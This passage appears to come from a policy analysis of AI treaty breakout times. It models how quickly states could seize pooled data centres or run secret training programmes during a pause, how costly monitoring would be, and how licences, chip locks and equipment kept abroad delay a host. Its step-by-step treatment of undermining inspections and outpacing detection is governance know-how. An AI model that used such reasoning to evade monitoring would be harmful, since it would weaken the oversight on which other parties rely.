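Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement, based on the fastest completed build. He wants members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead if a lagging country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips and is starting to build. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. But it would be too long if construction became faster, or if the outsider had finished the building before anyone noticed.

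### Open seizure and secret breakout

A short breakout is not always the most dangerous one, because other states can start responding only when they notice it. The time they have left is

time left = breakout time − time until others notice

If a host openly seizes 100,000 running H100-equivalents, it needs 65 days to match Grok 4's training run. Other states notice on the first day, so they have 64 days to respond. If a government uses 10,000 hidden chips instead, it needs 579 days, but other states have only nine days to respond if nobody finds the chips until day 570. A response that takes 20 days would therefore stop the faster breakout but come too late for the slower one.

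The discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why the warning matters. The critic who wrote the post points out that nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and on each side knowing that the other has them. AI has no comparable signal, which the critic likens to relying on a panel of quarrelsome experts to decide whether missiles are in the air. Open seizure partly avoids this problem because the expulsion of inspectors is a much clearer signal.

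A host could also combine the two methods. Forethought expects a country breaking the Plan A deal to undermine the monitoring first and start its programme in secret. If a host completed half of its 58-day run before expelling the inspectors, it would need only 29 more days of computing. Even if the host still needed a week to secure the site, other states would have at most 36 days. The 65-day estimate therefore holds only if inspection works until the day of the seizure.

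Visibility also helps very little if a capable model is already at the site, because the host could be using it for AI research within a week. In that case, a slower secret project might be less dangerous, because inspectors would have more time to find it.

### How a pause can outlast its safeguards

Gan's November 2026 model estimates how long two rivals would keep to a pause as the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks. It does not include seizure or hosting.

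If the follower, which starts six months behind, secretly broke the 36-month pause as soon as it began, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of its progress would come from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must depend on its own slower research.

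Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so after a year the follower could do its own research twice as fast. The gap between the two countries' models has not changed, but the follower could close it sooner.

#### Where the critical window comes from

Gan values a race at 1.0 for each country, mutual restraint at 2.5 for each, and a breakout that the rival fails to answer at 3.2 for the country that breaks out. If a country cheats and is caught in time, the result is a race, so cheating is no better than restraint when the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

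Inspectors need to find cheating faster as the follower's catch-up time shrinks. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, inspectors would find a secret programme. To keep a 32 percent chance of finding the programme within the catch-up time, this rate must be at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months.

Monitoring also costs money. On the same scale of values, a rate of one finding a month would cost each country 27. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. The shortest catch-up time at which both conditions hold is

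critical window = 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Computing power compared with the start | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 12.00 months | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 2 times | 10.25 months | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 4 times | 8.61 months | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 8 times | 7.10 months | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 16 times | 5.74 months | 0.0667 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical window at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh what the countries gained from the pause.

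At the lowest monitoring rate that deters secret breakouts, 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from Plan A, while Gan chose the values and monitoring costs for illustration. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. It also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that time shrank as chips accumulated, the pause might hold only until month 12.4.

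Other changes move the end of cooperation just as far. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without help from diffusion, so the two countries would never agree at the assumed monitoring cost. Month 18.9 is therefore the result for one example and does not forecast how long a treaty would last.

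#### Applying the model to a seizure

Applying this model to a seized data centre is an inference, but extra computing power has the same effect in its equations wherever it comes from. If the follower quadrupled its research computing on the first day by seizing a site, its catch-up time would fall to 8.61 months, as if a year of the pause had already passed. A sixteenfold increase would reduce it to 5.74 months.

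A roughly ninefold increase would bring the follower to the critical window immediately. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Nine times that is about 15 percent, which a large pooled facility could plausibly hold. However, a small host with no research programme might be much more than six months behind, and would then need longer to catch up.

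The useful comparison for an open seizure is between the catch-up time and the time the leader needs to notice and restart. The critical window is a poor test here because it depends on the cost of discovering something hidden. Even with a catch-up time of 5.74 months, a leader that noticed a seizure at once and needed two months to restart would have more than three months to spare. But if the follower secretly resumed work at month 12 and inspectors took ten months to find out, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

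Restarting is no answer for governments that want nobody to build superintelligence. They would have to stop the host instead.

Pooling could also make monitoring cheaper, since inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation in the model. Consolidation could therefore strengthen a pause against secret work while making seizure more rewarding, though nobody has measured either effect.

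### Why breakout gets faster at the same sites

A site that seems safe when governments sign the agreement may not stay safe as chips and algorithms improve, even if no chips cross a border. The table starts with a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It combines the historical trend in algorithms, which need a third as much computing power each year for the same result, with Gan's assumption that computing power grows fourfold each year.

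| Time since the agreement | Better algorithms only | More computing power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58 days | 58 days | 58 days |
| 1 year | 19 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| 2 years | 6 days | 4 days | 10 hours |

Limiting the number of buildings would not prevent any of this. Limiting H100-equivalents would stop the growth in the third column, but only restrictions on research could stop the decline in the second.

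Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow. Forethought argues that the plan would also create a stockpile of unused algorithms. Companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost immediately. As more countries gathered enough chips to use these methods, more of them could break out.

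Forethought leans towards halting the construction of chips and factories while letting software improve slowly, partly because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. More chips may also allow safer AI, because developers could use large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought is not sure its preferred approach is safer overall, but for breakout time alone, a fixed stock of chips is clearly better than a growing one.

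### One case with every safeguard

Suppose foreign owners want to pool 500,000 H100-equivalents, either all in one country or divided equally among five. They could also require one-day operating licences, or store the chips switched off and keep the network equipment abroad. Also suppose that the host that breaks out wants to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The following delays are assumptions, because nobody has tested them:

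- 7 days to take control of a running site and restart it;
- 120 days to defeat the locks that enforce the licences;
- 90 days to obtain and install the missing network equipment.

The host can work on all three at once, so the estimate is the longest delay that applies plus the computing time. Computing takes about 12 days with 500,000 chips and 58 days with 100,000. The last column shows the estimate if the host already knows how to defeat the locks.

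| Arrangement | Breakout time if the locks work | Breakout time if the locks fail |
|---|---|---|
| One host, running site, no locks | 19 days | 19 days |
| Five hosts, running sites, no locks | 65 days | 65 days |
| One host, running site, one-day licences | 132 days | 19 days |
| Five hosts, running sites, one-day licences | 178 days | 65 days |
| One host, stored chips with locks, network equipment abroad | 132 days | 102 days |
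| Five hosts, stored chips with locks, network equipment abroad | 178 days | 148 days |

Adding up every delay for the last arrangement gives 275 days, which overstates the breakout time by 97 days. Keeping the network equipment abroad adds no delay while the locks hold, because the host can replace the equipment while it is still trying to get past the locks. The measure helps only if the locks fail. If other states need 90 days to respond, only the two arrangements with stored chips give them enough time whether or not the locks work.

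Licence length also affects breakout time. If the issuer stops renewals as soon as the seizure begins, a one-day licence expires before the host has finished restarting the site. With a 30-day licence, a single host with all 500,000 chips would finish on day 19, without having to defeat the locks. If the chips were split among five hosts, one host would get 23 days of computing before its chips stopped, and would finish on day 155 instead of day 178.

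Dividing the chips makes no difference if the host only wants to run an existing model. The host could start after seven days at an unlocked running site, after 120 days if the locks worked, or after 90 days if the locks failed but the network equipment was abroad.

Whether pooling has helped depends on how these totals compare with the time the host would have needed without it. If the host originally had 10,000 chips and could not buy more, it would have needed 579 days, so even the safest arrangement shortens its breakout time by more than a year. If it could instead have bought 100,000 chips and matched the fastest completed build, it would have needed about 180 days, and the safest arrangement would leave its breakout time almost unchanged.

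### When each answer holds

Consolidation lengthens a country's breakout time if most of its usable chips leave and it can't replace them quickly. A great power that keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents at home can still finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. For a smaller AI power that sends all its chips abroad, the delay lasts only as long as governments control new chip sales, and it is shorter if the country keeps empty data centres ready to use.

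Having inspectors monitor large data centres in place hardly changes breakout time, but it gives earlier warning. That warning is useful only if other states can act within days or weeks. Moving those data centres to a domestic hub adds little. Gathering small clusters into a hub makes breakout faster, but it may still be worthwhile if inspectors would otherwise miss the clusters.

Breakout becomes faster when a country with few chips receives a working site. Pooling chips abroad avoids this only if the locks and missing parts delay the host for at least as long as it would have needed to get the same capability on its own. Good safeguards might achieve that if the host could soon have bought chips and built a data centre, but they would probably have to hold for years if it had no other way to get the chips.

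The figure that matters for the whole agreement is the shortest time any country's breakout would leave for a response. Sending a small state's chips abroad does not improve that figure if a great power can still break out in 13 days, and it may make matters worse by giving the host a breakout option too. Pooling abroad therefore makes most sense for chips that nobody needs to run, after the great powers have placed their own chips under effective control. If a host could use an existing model to do AI research, the parties should compare only the delays before the chips start working.
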